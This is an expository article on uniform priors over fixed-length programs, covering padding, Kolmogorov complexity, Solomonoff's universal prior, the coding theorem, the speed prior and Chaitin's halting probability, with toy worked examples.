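# Uniform priors over programs of fixed length, and what typical programs do

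## What does it mean to pick a program at random?

A computer program is a finite string of bits, and there are 2^n strings of length n. The uniform prior over programs of length n gives each of them the same probability, 2^-n. A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds over a set of hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Here, each hypothesis is that a particular one of the 2^n programs is running. This prior belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by the programs that print it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces the field to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently between 1964 and 1966. Solomonoff needed a prior for the theory of prediction he wanted to build. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used random programs as a starting point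 for guesses about trained systems.

Fixing the length of programs makes a uniform draw possible. There are infinitely many programs of finite length, and no distribution can give them all the same probability, because any positive probability would add up to more than one and a probability of zero would add up to zero. So one either fixes the length or lets probability fall as programs get longer, and the two approaches are closely related.

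### Programs and the machines that run them

The same string of bits can do different things on different machines, so picking a program at random means little until the machine is specified. The usual starting point is the Turing machine, an idealised device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of internal states and a finite list of rules. Each rule covers one combination of state and scanned symbol and specifies what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next.

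The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a small example, a machine that prints 0101... for ever on a blank tape. It has two states, two symbols (0 doubles as the blank) and four rules. Two of the rules never apply, because the head keeps moving right onto blank squares and never reads a 1. If a rule picks one of two symbols, two directions and two next states, there are 8 ways to write a rule and 4,096 ways to write a list of four. Sixty-four of those lists contain the two working rules, and all 64 machines behave identically on a blank tape. Padding is any part of a program that one can change without changing what the program does, like the two unused rules here. A behaviour that leaves more room for padding turns up more often in a random draw.

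That small machine has its rules built in. A universal machine takes the rules as input. Given the number i of a Turing machine and a string x, it carries out the steps that machine i would carry out on x. Once the universal machine is fixed, only the input string can vary, so Bédard calls the input the program. Interpreters for Python, C or Lisp can serve as universal machines, and so can Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. If they are right, using only one universal machine excludes no computable behaviour, although limiting program length still does.

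### A language with sixteen programs

Universal machines are awkward for worked examples, so this example uses a language that is far from universal. Every program is four bits long. If the first bit is 0, the machine prints the second bit and ignores the last two. If the first bit is 1, the machine prints the last three bits. The table lists all sixteen programs by output.

| Output | Programs that print it | Probability, drawing a program | Probability, drawing an output |
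|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011 | 4/16 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111 | 4/16 | 1/10 |
| 000 | 1000 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 001 | 1001 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 010 | 1010 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 011 | 1011 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 1100 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 101 | 1101 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 110 | 1110 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 111 | 1111 | 1/16 | 1/10 |

A program drawn uniformly from the 16 four-bit programs prints "0" with probability 4/16 and "011" with probability 1/16. The prior gives every program the same probability, so the preference for "0" comes from the language, in which "0" needs only two bits and leaves two as padding, while "011" uses all four. Balduzzi (2014) states the general rule as a lemma in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*. When a function maps a finite set of equally probable inputs to outputs, the probability of an output is the fraction of inputs that lead to it.

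Without their padding, the sixteen programs reduce to ten strings: 00, 01, and the eight from 1000 to 1111. None of these is the beginning of another, so they form a prefix-free code, and a machine can tell where a program ends from the program's own bits. Bédard gives an example of a code without this property. If the letters A, B, C and D are coded as 10, 110, 1 and 0, the string 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. With the prefix-free codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the stream 0111010110 can only mean ADABC, and a reader can decode each letter as soon as its last bit arrives. Ordinary programming languages are also prefix-free. Balduzzi points out that the syntax of C++ marks where a program ends, so a compiler could ignore any bits after that point. Balduzzi uses this to give programs of different lengths a common length of n bits. A working program of t bits becomes 2^(n-t) programs of n bits, one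 for each way of filling the remaining space.

The length of the working part is related to Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x on a given universal prefix-free machine. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* contrasts two strings of 64 bits. One is "01" repeated 32 times, and that phrase describes it completely. The other has no visible pattern, and presumably has no description shorter than the string itself. In the toy language, the nearest equivalent of K is 2 bits for "0" and 4 bits for "011". Their probabilities in the table are exactly 2^-2 and 2^-4, a small example of how drawing programs uniformly penalizes outputs that need longer working parts.

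K depends on the machine. Bédard proves that switching from one suitable universal machine to another changes K by at most a constant. This constant is the same for every string, but it may be large.

### Outputs, programs and parameters

"Pick one at random, all equally likely" is an incomplete instruction unless we specify whether to pick a program or an output. As the last two columns of the table show, the probability of a one-bit output is 1/2 if we draw uniformly from the 16 programs, 8 of which produce one, but 1/5 if we draw uniformly from the 10 outputs, 2 of which are one bit long.

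*A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) describes algorithmic probability as replacing a randomly chosen string with a randomly chosen program that outputs a string. When the string itself is chosen by chance, each string of n bits has probability 1/2^n. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, use an example to show why one might choose programs instead. Suppose an unknown process prints one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce that string with a probability of about 10^-30, the same as any other particular string of a hundred bits. Yet almost everyone who saw the hundred 1s would suspect a simple mechanism. Pierre-Simon Laplace had made this observation by about 1800, but he lacked the tools to quantify it.

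Programs often take inputs, and then the natural object to count is a function, which specifies an output for every input. A function with finitely many inputs can be written as a string by listing its outputs in order. For example, a function that takes seven bits and returns one has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so 128 bits describe it, and there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. Choosing one of these functions uniformly at random is therefore the same as choosing a 128-bit string uniformly at random.

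Nearly all of those strings lack any pattern, because there are too few short programs to describe them. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n - 10 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings of length n can have a description that saves more than ten bits. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) apply this to search problems, in which an algorithm looks for the highest value of an unknown function. If all functions are equally probable, most of the probability is on nearly random ones, which helps to explain why no search method beats blind sampling on average. They suppose instead that some unknown program generated the function, and argue that a uniform prior over programs is then more natural. (They formalise this by feeding coin flips to a prefix-free machine, so their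 programs vary in length.) The argument seems reasonable, but it depends on the supposition that a program generated the function, and it doesn't specify which language the programs are in.

One can also be uniform over the parameters of a fixed structure. A neural network is the usual example: its designer settles the arrangement of units in advance, and the adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, determine which function it computes. Take a single unit with one binary input x, a weight w and a bias b. Let w and b each be either -1 or +1, and let the unit output 1 when wx + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. There are four settings:

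- w = +1, b = +1: the unit always outputs 1.
- w = +1, b = -1: it always outputs 0.
- w = -1, b = +1: it reverses its input.
- w = -1, b = -1: it always outputs 0.

There are four functions from one bit to one bit. Drawing a function uniformly would give each a probability of 1/4, but drawing the parameters uniformly gives "always 0" a probability of 1/2 and never produces the function that copies its input.

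*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies the same effect at a larger scale. Its network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, one binary output and roughly 2,000 parameters. It can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions from those inputs to that output. A distribution over the parameters induces a distribution over these functions, just as a distribution over programs induces one over outputs.

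Picking a network's parameters at random closely resembles picking a fixed-length program at random, but a fixed network is not a universal machine, and its parameters are usually real numbers. Researchers tend to draw these from a bell curve whose width they must choose. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that for one type of network, widening the curve weakened the tendency of random draws to give simple functions. "Random parameters", like "random program", is therefore an incomplete instruction unless the distribution is also specified.

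### Learning that a program passed a test

The prior applies before anyone has observed anything about the program. Usually we have observed something, such as that it printed certain data or gave the right answers on a set of examples. Conditioning means revising the prior to account for such an observation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after data D as P(h|D) = P(D|h) × P(h) / P(D). Hutter and colleagues remark that P(D|h), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, is often straightforward to compute, and that the conceptual difficulty lies in the prior P(h).

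For a program h that makes no random choices, the likelihood P(D|h) is trivial to compute, because it is 1 if the program passes a given test and 0 if it fails. Conditioning removes the programs that fail and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. If the remaining programs were equally probable before, they still are. In Balduzzi's description of prediction, the predictor keeps every padded program that agrees with the observations so far, draws one of them uniformly, and forecasts whatever it prints next.

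Suppose the toy machine has printed a 0 and may or may not print more. Eight programs are consistent with this, 0000 to 0011 and 1000 to 1011. Four of them stop there and four print two more bits, so the probability of stopping is 1/2. Under a uniform distribution over outputs, five outputs remain possible, "0", "000", "001", "010" and "011", so the probability of stopping is 1/5. Both figures are base rates. A base rate is the share of a reference class that has some property, used as a starting probability until more specific evidence is available. The observation is the same in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because one reference class consists of programs and the other of outputs.

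Now suppose the machine does continue. The next bit is 0 in two of the four remaining programs and 1 in the other two, so having seen a 0 doesn't help predict it. This part of the language behaves like a uniform distribution over strings, and such distributions don't support learning from experience. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours is equally probable, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

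Mingard and colleagues quantify the same failure. They took functions of seven bits and revealed the correct answers on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those answers, one for every way of filling in the other 64. A learner that picked uniformly among them did no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

A uniform draw of programs can do better than this, but only where the language gives some behaviours many more programs than others. The toy language does this for "0" and "1" but not for the longer strings. We have to prove or measure how far real languages do it and which behaviours they favour.

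This raises two questions that call for different methods. The first is what to expect of a program when we know only its length. The second is what to expect when we also know that it passed some test. The second question also covers the program's behavior outside the test, which the test does not constrain. With sixteen programs, a table answers both questions. With a universal machine, no single algorithm can fill in such a table for every length because, as Bédard explains, none can decide for every program whether it ever halts. A theorem of Henry Rice extends this limit to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The remaining options are to prove theorems about proportions and to run very large numbers of short programs and record what they do.

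## How does a uniform prior over fixed-length programs relate to one that penalises length?

On many machines the two priors give outputs nearly the same probabilities, because programs of a fixed length can contain bits that do nothing. The probability that a uniformly drawn n-bit program outputs x is P_n(x), the number of n-bit programs that output x divided by 2^n. A length-penalised prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. P_n(x) has no explicit length penalty, since all the programs it counts are equally long. But a computation that needs fewer bits leaves more of the n bits unused, so more n-bit programs carry it out, which has much the same effect as the penalty.

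### Counting the copies

Some machines stop reading their program once they have all the instructions they need. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) calls such machines "self-delimiting". Whether they halt depends only on the bits they read, not on the length of the string supplied. If we call the bits read the program's core, then the cores for such a machine form a prefix-free set.

If a core of k bits outputs x and n is at least k, Balduzzi's padding turns the core into 2^(n-k) programs of n bits, all of which output x. Dividing by 2^n, the number of n-bit programs, gives the core a share of 2^-k. This share doesn't depend on n, and it equals the weight the core gets under a prior that penalises length.

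At n = 20, for example, an 8-bit core has 2^12 = 4,096 copies and a 14-bit core has 2^6 = 64. There are 1,048,576 programs of 20 bits, so the shares are 1/256 and 1/16,384. The six extra bits make the longer core's share 64 times smaller. At n = 21, each core has twice as many copies, but there are also twice as many programs, so the shares stay the same.

No program can begin with two different cores, so their shares add. If x has exactly two cores, of 3 and 5 bits, P_n(x) is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32 for every n of at least 5. In general, P_n(x) is the sum of 2^-k over all the cores of at most n bits that output x, where k is the core's length. Raising n can only add cores to this sum, so P_n(x) rises towards the sum over all cores as n grows without limit. On a universal self-delimiting machine, that sum is exactly m(x), the universal prior.

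People usually define m(x) with coin tosses instead of a fixed program length. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) describes an ordinary program with an added instruction that sets a variable to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The machine tosses a coin only when it reaches that instruction. Tossing n coins beforehand and supplying the results in order would give the same output, unless the machine needed more than n. Since a machine that runs for n steps can use at most n random bits, n tosses are enough for every run of that length and many longer ones.

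This also gives the lower bound on P_n(x). The shortest core that outputs x has K(x) bits. On a self-delimiting machine, P_n(x) is zero if n is less than K(x), and at least 2^-K(x) otherwise.

### Weights that add up to one

Skipping the padding and giving every bit string a weight of 2^-length doesn't produce a probability distribution. The two one-bit strings have a total weight of 1, the four two-bit strings add another 1, and so does every further length, so the sum is infinite and no rescaling can make the weights sum to 1.

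Over a prefix-free set, the same weights, 2^-length, sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and counting copies proves it. If there are finitely many cores and the longest has n bits, then each core of k bits accounts for 2^(n-k) of the n-bit strings. No string belongs to two cores, so together they account for at most 2^n strings, and dividing by 2^n gives the inequality. An infinite set satisfies it too, because every finite subset does. The toy language of the previous section has two cores of two bits and eight of four bits, so its sum is 2/4 + 8/16 = 1.

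On a universal machine the weights sum to less than 1, because some inputs make the machine run forever without producing a result. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, report that this bothered Solomonoff, who wanted to rescale the weights and argued about it at length with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay.

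Another option is to draw uniformly from all bit strings of length up to n, which by itself favours long programs. There are 2^(n+1) - 1 such strings, counting the empty one, and 2^n of them have length n. So slightly more than half the probability is on the maximum length, about a quarter is on the length below it, and so on. With n = 20, strings of ten bits or fewer get just under 0.1 per cent of the probability in total. Short cores recover their advantage only through padding. On a self-delimiting machine they recover nearly all of it, since the probability of x under this draw lies between half of P_n(x) and P_n(x).

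### Solomonoff's definitions

Solomonoff ran into the divergent sum at the start. According to Gács and Vitányi, he proposed in a 1960 technical report to give a sequence the probability 2^-n if its shortest binary description, meaning a program for a general-purpose computer, has n digits. Laplace's principle of indifference gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another, and Gács and Vitányi see Solomonoff's theory as a revival of it because all descriptions of the same length get the same probability. This applies the fixed-length uniform prior at every length at once, so the weights sum to 1 at each length and to infinity overall.

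His remedy in the report was to multiply the weight of a string of length k by (1 - ε)^k, where ε is a small positive number. Gács and Vitányi call this ad hoc. The strings of length k then have a total weight of (1 - ε)^k, and these totals have a finite sum, so the weights can be rescaled to add up to one. Drawing a program with the rescaled weights is equivalent to picking a length at random and then picking a program of that length uniformly. If ε is 0.01, the average length is 100 bits. As ε shrinks, the programs drawn tend to be longer, and on a self-delimiting machine the probability of x approaches m(x), just as P_n(x) does.

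Solomonoff's published paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), presents four models, one of which assigns probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. He thought the first model was probably equivalent to the other three, and he gave few rigorous results. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, quotes the idea behind the machine-based models, which is that a string deserves a high prior probability if its descriptions are short, numerous, or both. So the theory considered the number of descriptions as well as their length from the beginning. Counting every description also solved a smaller problem that Gács and Vitányi mention. If only the shortest description counts, every probability has to be a power of two, and a general theory of prediction needs other values as well.

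Later authors replaced these definitions with a cleaner one that uses monotone machines. A monotone machine reads input bits as it needs them and can keep printing forever, but it cannot erase what it has printed. The prior probability M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is an endless series of fair coin tosses. The first n tosses are a uniform draw from the n-bit strings, so the modern definition includes the fixed-length prior as the distribution over the first n input bits.

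### One short program or many long ones

The universal prior m(x) adds up the weights of all the programs that output x, while K(x) is the length of only the shortest. Levin's coding theorem connects them. It states that, for some constant c and every string x,

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c × 2^-K(x).

K(x) and -log2 m(x) differ by at most a constant number of bits, which is the form that *Limit complexities revisited [once more]* (Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues, 2012) uses.

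The left half holds because the shortest program is one of those in the sum. The right half implies that a string with a huge number of long programs must also have a short one. Suppose x has 4,096 different cores of 30 bits each. Their combined weight is 2^12 × 2^-30 = 2^-18, so the theorem implies that x also has a program of about 18 bits, plus a constant.

The proof constructs that program. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps, for each string x, a running total of the weight found so far. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of two, 2^-k, the procedure reserves an unused codeword of k + 1 bits for x. Successive codewords for x get shorter, so each weighs at least twice as much as the one before, and together they weigh less than m(x). The reserved weight over all strings is therefore at most 1, and a stronger form of the Kraft inequality guarantees room for all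 the codewords even though the requests arrive one at a time. The length of the last codeword reserved for x is within two bits of -log2 m(x). The universal machine can imitate the machine that decodes these codewords by adding a fixed number of bits to each program.

Together with the padding count, the theorem shows that on a universal self-delimiting machine, P_n(x) lies between 2^-K(x) and c × 2^-K(x) for every n ≥ K(x). The fixed-length prior therefore comes within a constant factor of its final value as soon as the shortest program fits. Gács and Vitányi conclude that relying on the shortest explanation gives much the same results as relying on the prediction that most explanations support. The connection is a little looser for monotone machines. If the shortest input that makes the machine print x, perhaps with more after it, has 1,000 bits, their bound allows -log2 M(x) to be smaller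 by up to about 20 bits, which is a factor of about a million in probability.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues that this derivation justifies Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. It assumes that a uniformly sampled program, run on a universal machine, generated our world, and derives a preference for simple worlds from that assumption. Sterkenburg disagrees with this kind of justification, arguing that the preference for simplicity in Solomonoff's theory is itself a particular assumption about induction.

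Sterkenburg (2017) also shows, in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, that the fair coin tosses can be replaced with any other computable distribution over infinite inputs that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, such as tosses of a heavily biased coin. Taken over all the universal monotone machines compatible with the new distribution, the resulting class of priors is the same as before. Any one machine may still give different probabilities when the distribution changes. But if the class of priors is the same whichever distribution is used, fairness between programs can't be the source of the preference for simplicity. That preference must come from the machine, so the choice of machine needs its own defence.

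### Does the limit work on plain machines?

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses a talk in which Lucius Bushnaq used the padding argument to suggest why trained neural networks generalise. In a footnote, Bushnaq notes that the usual formula, a sum over programs weighted by length, is for prefix machines, and that an equivalent definition for plain Turing machines takes the uniform distribution over all programs of a fixed length and lets that length go to infinity.

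The footnote is correct if "plain" means a machine that reads as much of the string as it needs and ignores the rest. In that case, the limit is exactly m(x). In algorithmic information theory, though, a plain machine normally receives a finite string whose end it can detect. Gács and Vitányi mention that Solomonoff first used machines of this kind, with markers around the input, and that this led to awkward convergence problems.

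*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) describes a standard plain universal machine. Its programs begin with a header that names another machine, with every bit of the name doubled and 01 at the end, and the remaining bits are that machine's input. One possible header names a self-delimiting universal machine. If this header has h bits, then P_n(x) is at least 2^-h × 2^-K(x) whenever n is at least K(x) + h. So the lower bound also holds on plain machines, but it is weaker by a constant factor.

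The upper bound on P_n(x) becomes a constant times m(x|n), the universal prior given n. A computer that is given n can run all the n-bit programs in parallel and count how many have produced each output. These counts never fall, so P_n is a semimeasure that the computer can approximate from below. Up to a constant factor, the largest such semimeasure is m(x|n), which gives the bound. A program that needs to be given n can be made self-contained by adding a description of n, which takes K(n) bits, so m(x|n) is at most about 2^K(n) times m(x).

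Under the uniform prior, programs that measure their own length can give some long outputs more weight than m does. Consider an h-bit header for the machine that prints one 0 for each bit of its input, whatever the bits are. At every length n, at least 2^-h of all programs print a row of n - h zeros. Under m, these rows must become arbitrarily improbable as they get longer, because the probabilities of all the rows sum to at most 1.

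That example changes the output along with n. For a fixed output x, P_n(x) usually has no limit as n grows. Suppose all the strings are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a machine counts the bits of its input, works out how many times 2 divides the count, and prints the string with the resulting number. It prints string number 5 whenever the number of input bits is an odd multiple of 32, such as 32, 96 or 160. So for every string x, however complex, P_n(x) is at least 2^-h for infinitely many n, where h is now the length of this machine's header. Any limit of P_n(x) would therefore be at least 2^-h. At most 2^h strings can have limits that large, because the probabilities at each n add up to no more than 1, so for all other strings P_n(x) keeps fluctuating.

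One could try to correct the footnote by using the limit inferior of P_n(x), the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The limit inferior exists, but it gives a different prior. Bienvenu and colleagues (2012) prove that the limit inferior of m(x|n) equals, up to a constant factor, the universal prior of a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. On the standard plain machine, P_n(x) stays within a constant factor of m(x|n) once n is large enough, so its limit inferior also equals the oracle prior up to a constant factor.

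The length n replaces the oracle by serving as a time limit. Let x be the number of programs of at most 1,000 bits that halt on the universal plain machine. Bienvenu and colleagues (2015) show that the shortest description of such a count is about as long as the programs it counts, so m(x) is no more than a constant times 2^-1000. But a short program can run all the programs of up to 1,000 bits for n steps each, where n is its own padded length, and print how many halted. This count is correct once n exceeds the running time of the slowest program that halts. The short program contains some fixed instructions and the number 1,000, which takes 22 bits in the doubled code. Its share of all programs of length n is therefore something like a constant times 2^-22 for every sufficiently large n.

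A "sufficiently large" length may be enormous, because no computable formula bounds how long the slowest of these programs runs. At lengths anyone could write down, the discrepancy is much smaller. K(n) is at most about log2 n plus a smaller term, so for programs of a million bits the uniform prior on a plain machine overstates the probability of an output by at most 20 to 30 bits, again up to a constant. If two outputs differ in complexity by thousands of bits, the fixed-length prior still ranks them correctly. The footnote seems acceptable as a rule of thumb for a given finite length, but wrong as a statement about limits for machines that can detect where their input ends.

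Drawing the length at random removes most of the problem. Suppose length k has probability 1/(k(k+1)); these probabilities add up to 1 and fall slowly as k grows. The combined prior no longer depends on n, so it is at most a constant times m(x). It is also at least a constant times 2^-K(x) / K(x), because the chosen length is big enough to fit the shortest program with probability about 1/K(x). Solomonoff's factor (1 - ε)^k also amounts to choosing a random length, but for fixed ε it falls exponentially, which reduces the weight of complex outputs more.

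Under another reading, an n-bit string is a program only if a self-delimiting machine reads all n bits and then halts. This excludes padding, and P_n(x) then tends to zero for every x. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that even the share of n-bit strings that halt tends to zero on such machines. This follows from the Kraft inequality, since the shares for all lengths must add up to at most 1.

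### Languages in which every bit matters

Some languages don't allow padding. The simplest example is a machine that prints whatever program it is given. Each n-bit string then has exactly one program of length n, so the uniform prior over programs gives the uniform prior over strings.

Even a language that can compress simple strings may not favour them under a uniform prior over programs of fixed length. Bienvenu and colleagues (2015) construct a machine that is optimal, meaning that its shortest descriptions are at most a constant longer than those on any other machine, and on which no two programs of the same length have the same output. The construction runs an existing optimal machine and copies its outputs to new programs of the same length, leaving out any output that has already appeared at that length. A string of a million zeros has a very short program on this machine. But P_n(x)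 can only be 0 or 2^-n, so among the outputs that n-bit programs produce, the simple ones are no more probable than the others.

A uniform draw therefore favours simple outputs only if the language has short descriptions of them and also repeats those descriptions in many padded versions. The counterexample is contrived, and the same authors prove that it lacks a property one would expect of a practical language, namely that a procedure that always finishes can translate programs from any other language into it, lengthening them by at most a constant. They also point out that an optimal machine may halt on no string of even length, in which case P_n(x) is zero for every even n. Some earlier work on the halting problem avoided these cases by requiring each computable function to occupy at least a constant fraction of the n-bit programs for all large enough n, which builds the padding property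 into the definition of the language.

Boolean circuits are a less artificial case. A boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes something simple, such as whether two bits are both 1. In the same discussion as Bushnaq's footnote, Kaarel proposes a Solomonoff-like standard for learning boolean functions: draw circuits from a prior that penalises size, keep those that agree with the examples seen so far, and predict with them. Kaarel would like to replace this prior with a uniform one over all circuits up to a certain size, as a step towards explaining neural networks. As far as Kaarel knew, whether the two are equivalent was an open problem. Kaarel suspected that the equivalence might be false without a careful set-up, and that it might hold only up to some maximum size.

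A small calculation supports the suspicion. Suppose a circuit has seven inputs and a row of gates, each gate draws its two wires at random from the inputs and the earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. If the last gate reads inputs 1 and 2, all the other gates are padding. With ten gates, the last one chooses from 16 wires and picks this pair with probability 2/256. With a hundred gates, it chooses from 106 wires and the probability is 2/11,236, about 44 times smaller. The share of this small circuit therefore shrinks as gates are added, whereas the share of a program's core stays fixed as n grows. Larger circuits that compute the same function in a roundabout way might make up the loss, but a proof of the equivalence would have to show that they do.

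One could force the result by writing each circuit as a self-delimiting description and padding the descriptions to a common length. But this is a uniform prior over padded descriptions, and the question was about a uniform prior over circuits. Kaarel also points out that the prior probably depends heavily on which circuits are allowed and on the language used to describe them.

### Charging for running time

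Neither P_n(x) nor m(x) accounts for how long a program runs. A program that takes a trillion years to print x counts as much as one of the same length that takes a second. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, adds a penalty for running time, and it can also be described with coin tosses. We toss a coin until it comes up heads, and if this takes i tosses, we allow the machine 2^i steps. Each time the machine then needs an input bit as it runs, we toss the coin to supply one and halve the allowance.

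A program of k bits that needs t steps can finish only if the initial allowance was at least about 2^k × t, which has probability roughly 1/(2^k × t). The coin must also produce the right k bits, which has probability 2^-k. The speed prior therefore gives the program a weight of about 2^-2k / t, which includes the length penalty 2^-k twice and the time penalty 1/t once.

Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proposed a variant in 2016 with the weight 2^-k / t, in which doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. This variant can rank programs differently from Schmidhuber's version. For example, a 30-bit program that takes 2^20 steps (about a million) and a 40-bit program that takes 64 steps have weights of 2^-50 and 2^-46 under the variant, so the longer, faster program is 16 times as probable. Under Schmidhuber's version their weights are about 2^-80 and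 2^-86, so the shorter, slower program is 64 times as probable.

The variant also has a fixed-length form, which draws n bits uniformly, runs them as a program, and, if the program finishes after t steps, keeps the result with probability 1/t. A self-delimiting machine never reads the padding, so the padding adds no running time. A core of k bits again has 2^(n-k) copies, so its total weight is 2^-k / t, as in the variant.

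Penalising time makes the prior computable. One can't compute m(x), because no algorithm can decide in general which programs halt. With a time penalty, the programs still running after t steps can contribute at most 1/t between them, so one can stop there with an error of at most 1/t. Even so, Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that computing their prior takes more than polynomial time, though doubly exponential time is enough. They also showed that it learns to predict sequences drawn from any probability distribution that a computer can estimate in polynomial time. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they proved good prediction only for deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, and left open whether it also predicts random ones well.

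## Do most programs of a given length halt?

Whether most programs of a given length halt depends on the language. Almost every large program halts in one well-studied model, but almost none does in a closely related one. On the machines of algorithmic information theory, as programs get longer, the share that halts either approaches an uncomputable number or has no limit.

On a machine that gives its output when it stops, a program that runs for ever has no output, so the share of programs that halt is the probability that a uniformly drawn program produces any output. Halting is undecidable, but this doesn't settle how often an algorithm that tries to decide it must fail. We can eventually confirm that a program halts by running it, so the difficulty is recognising programs that never halt, and an algorithm might still recognise nearly all of them. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that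 this possibility is hard to state precisely, because although halting is undecidable in all reasonable languages, it is easy to imagine a universal language in which most programs halt, or hang, for some trivial reason.

### Chaitin's halting probability

Chaitin defined the halting probability, written Ω, as the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts when fair coin tosses supply its program. It is the sum of 2^-k over all halting programs, where k is the program's length, and it equals the sum of m(x) over all outputs x. If a self-delimiting machine ignores padding, the share of n-bit strings on which it halts rises towards Ω as n grows, just as P_n(x) rises towards m(x). The limiting share on these machines is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, but its value depends on the machine and no algorithm can compute it.

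The first n binary digits of Ω would determine which programs of up to n bits halt. One would run all programs in parallel, adding 2^-k to a total whenever a k-bit program halts, and stop once the total reached the number formed by those n digits. Any program of at most n bits still running then would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^-n and push the total above Ω.

Without padding, the share of n-bit strings that halt on a self-delimiting machine tends to zero, as the previous section explained. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Cristian Calude and Michael Stay contrast this with universal machines that can detect the end of their input. On those machines, the share stays above some positive number. One possible header specifies a machine that halts on every input, and if that header has h bits, a share 2^-h of all long programs start with it and therefore halt.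 They remark that in general one cannot compute an upper bound lower than 1.

### Programs that are still running

Calude and Stay use a small machine with eight 3-bit programs to illustrate how probable it is that a program that has run for a long time will later halt. Two of the programs halt at the first step, four more halt within 17 steps, and two never halt. After five steps, six programs are still running and four of them will halt, so the probability is 2/3. On a universal machine, no algorithm can complete such a table of halting times for every program length.

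Their main theorem is that, for some constant c, an N-bit program still running after 2^(2N+2c+1) steps cannot halt at any later algorithmically random time. A time is algorithmically random if it has no description much shorter than its binary digits. Their abstract gives a lower threshold, 2^(N+constant), than the proof does.

The proof turns a halting program into a description of its own running time. If an N-bit program halts after exactly t steps, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. The extra instructions take at most c bits, so t has a description of at most N + c bits. If N is 100 and c is 20, every halting time of a 100-bit program has a description of at most 120 bits. A random time beyond the threshold of 2^241 has no description shorter than about 230 bits, so no 100-bit program can halt at such a time.

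Nearly all large numbers are random in this sense, so the theorem implies that programs halt at only a small share of late times. The theorem doesn't limit how many programs halt late, because many programs can halt at the same time. Suppose a header of h bits selects a machine that counts its k input bits, idles for 2^(4k) steps, and then halts. For large N, a share 2^-h of all N-bit programs halts after the threshold, all at the same highly compressible time. If the header is a single bit, half of all programs do this, and the language can still be universal because the other half can run any computation.

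The title's claim holds in a stronger sense for self-delimiting machines that ignore padding. The share of n-bit strings on which such a machine halts after step t is at most Ω minus the total weight of the programs that have halted by step t. This difference shrinks to zero as t grows. With a deadline of 2^n steps, the share that halts late therefore tends to zero as n grows, while the share that never halts tends to 1 - Ω. The convergence may be extremely slow, since a computable bound on its speed would make Ω computable.

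Calude and Stay also derive an actual probability by assuming that running times follow some computable distribution. For any k, they can then compute a time after which a program still running has a probability below 2^-k of ever halting. This result depends heavily on the assumption, since every such distribution makes long times rare. They acknowledge that the answer also depends on how much work the machine does in a single step, and that the thresholds are far too large to reach in practice. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that halts only if the conjecture is false takes 3,484 bits on one natural machine, so its failure to halt would count as evidence only after more than 2^3484 steps.

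*Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2014) gives the best possible threshold. Programs are numbered in order of length, so an N-bit program has a number x of about 2^N, and r(t) is a computable function that grows without limit but more slowly than t. If program x halts at a time t for which t/r(t) exceeds a constant times x, then t is compressible, meaning that some program with a number below t/r(t) prints it. When r is the logarithm, this condition holds once t exceeds a constant multiple of N × 2^N steps, which is far below 2^(2N).

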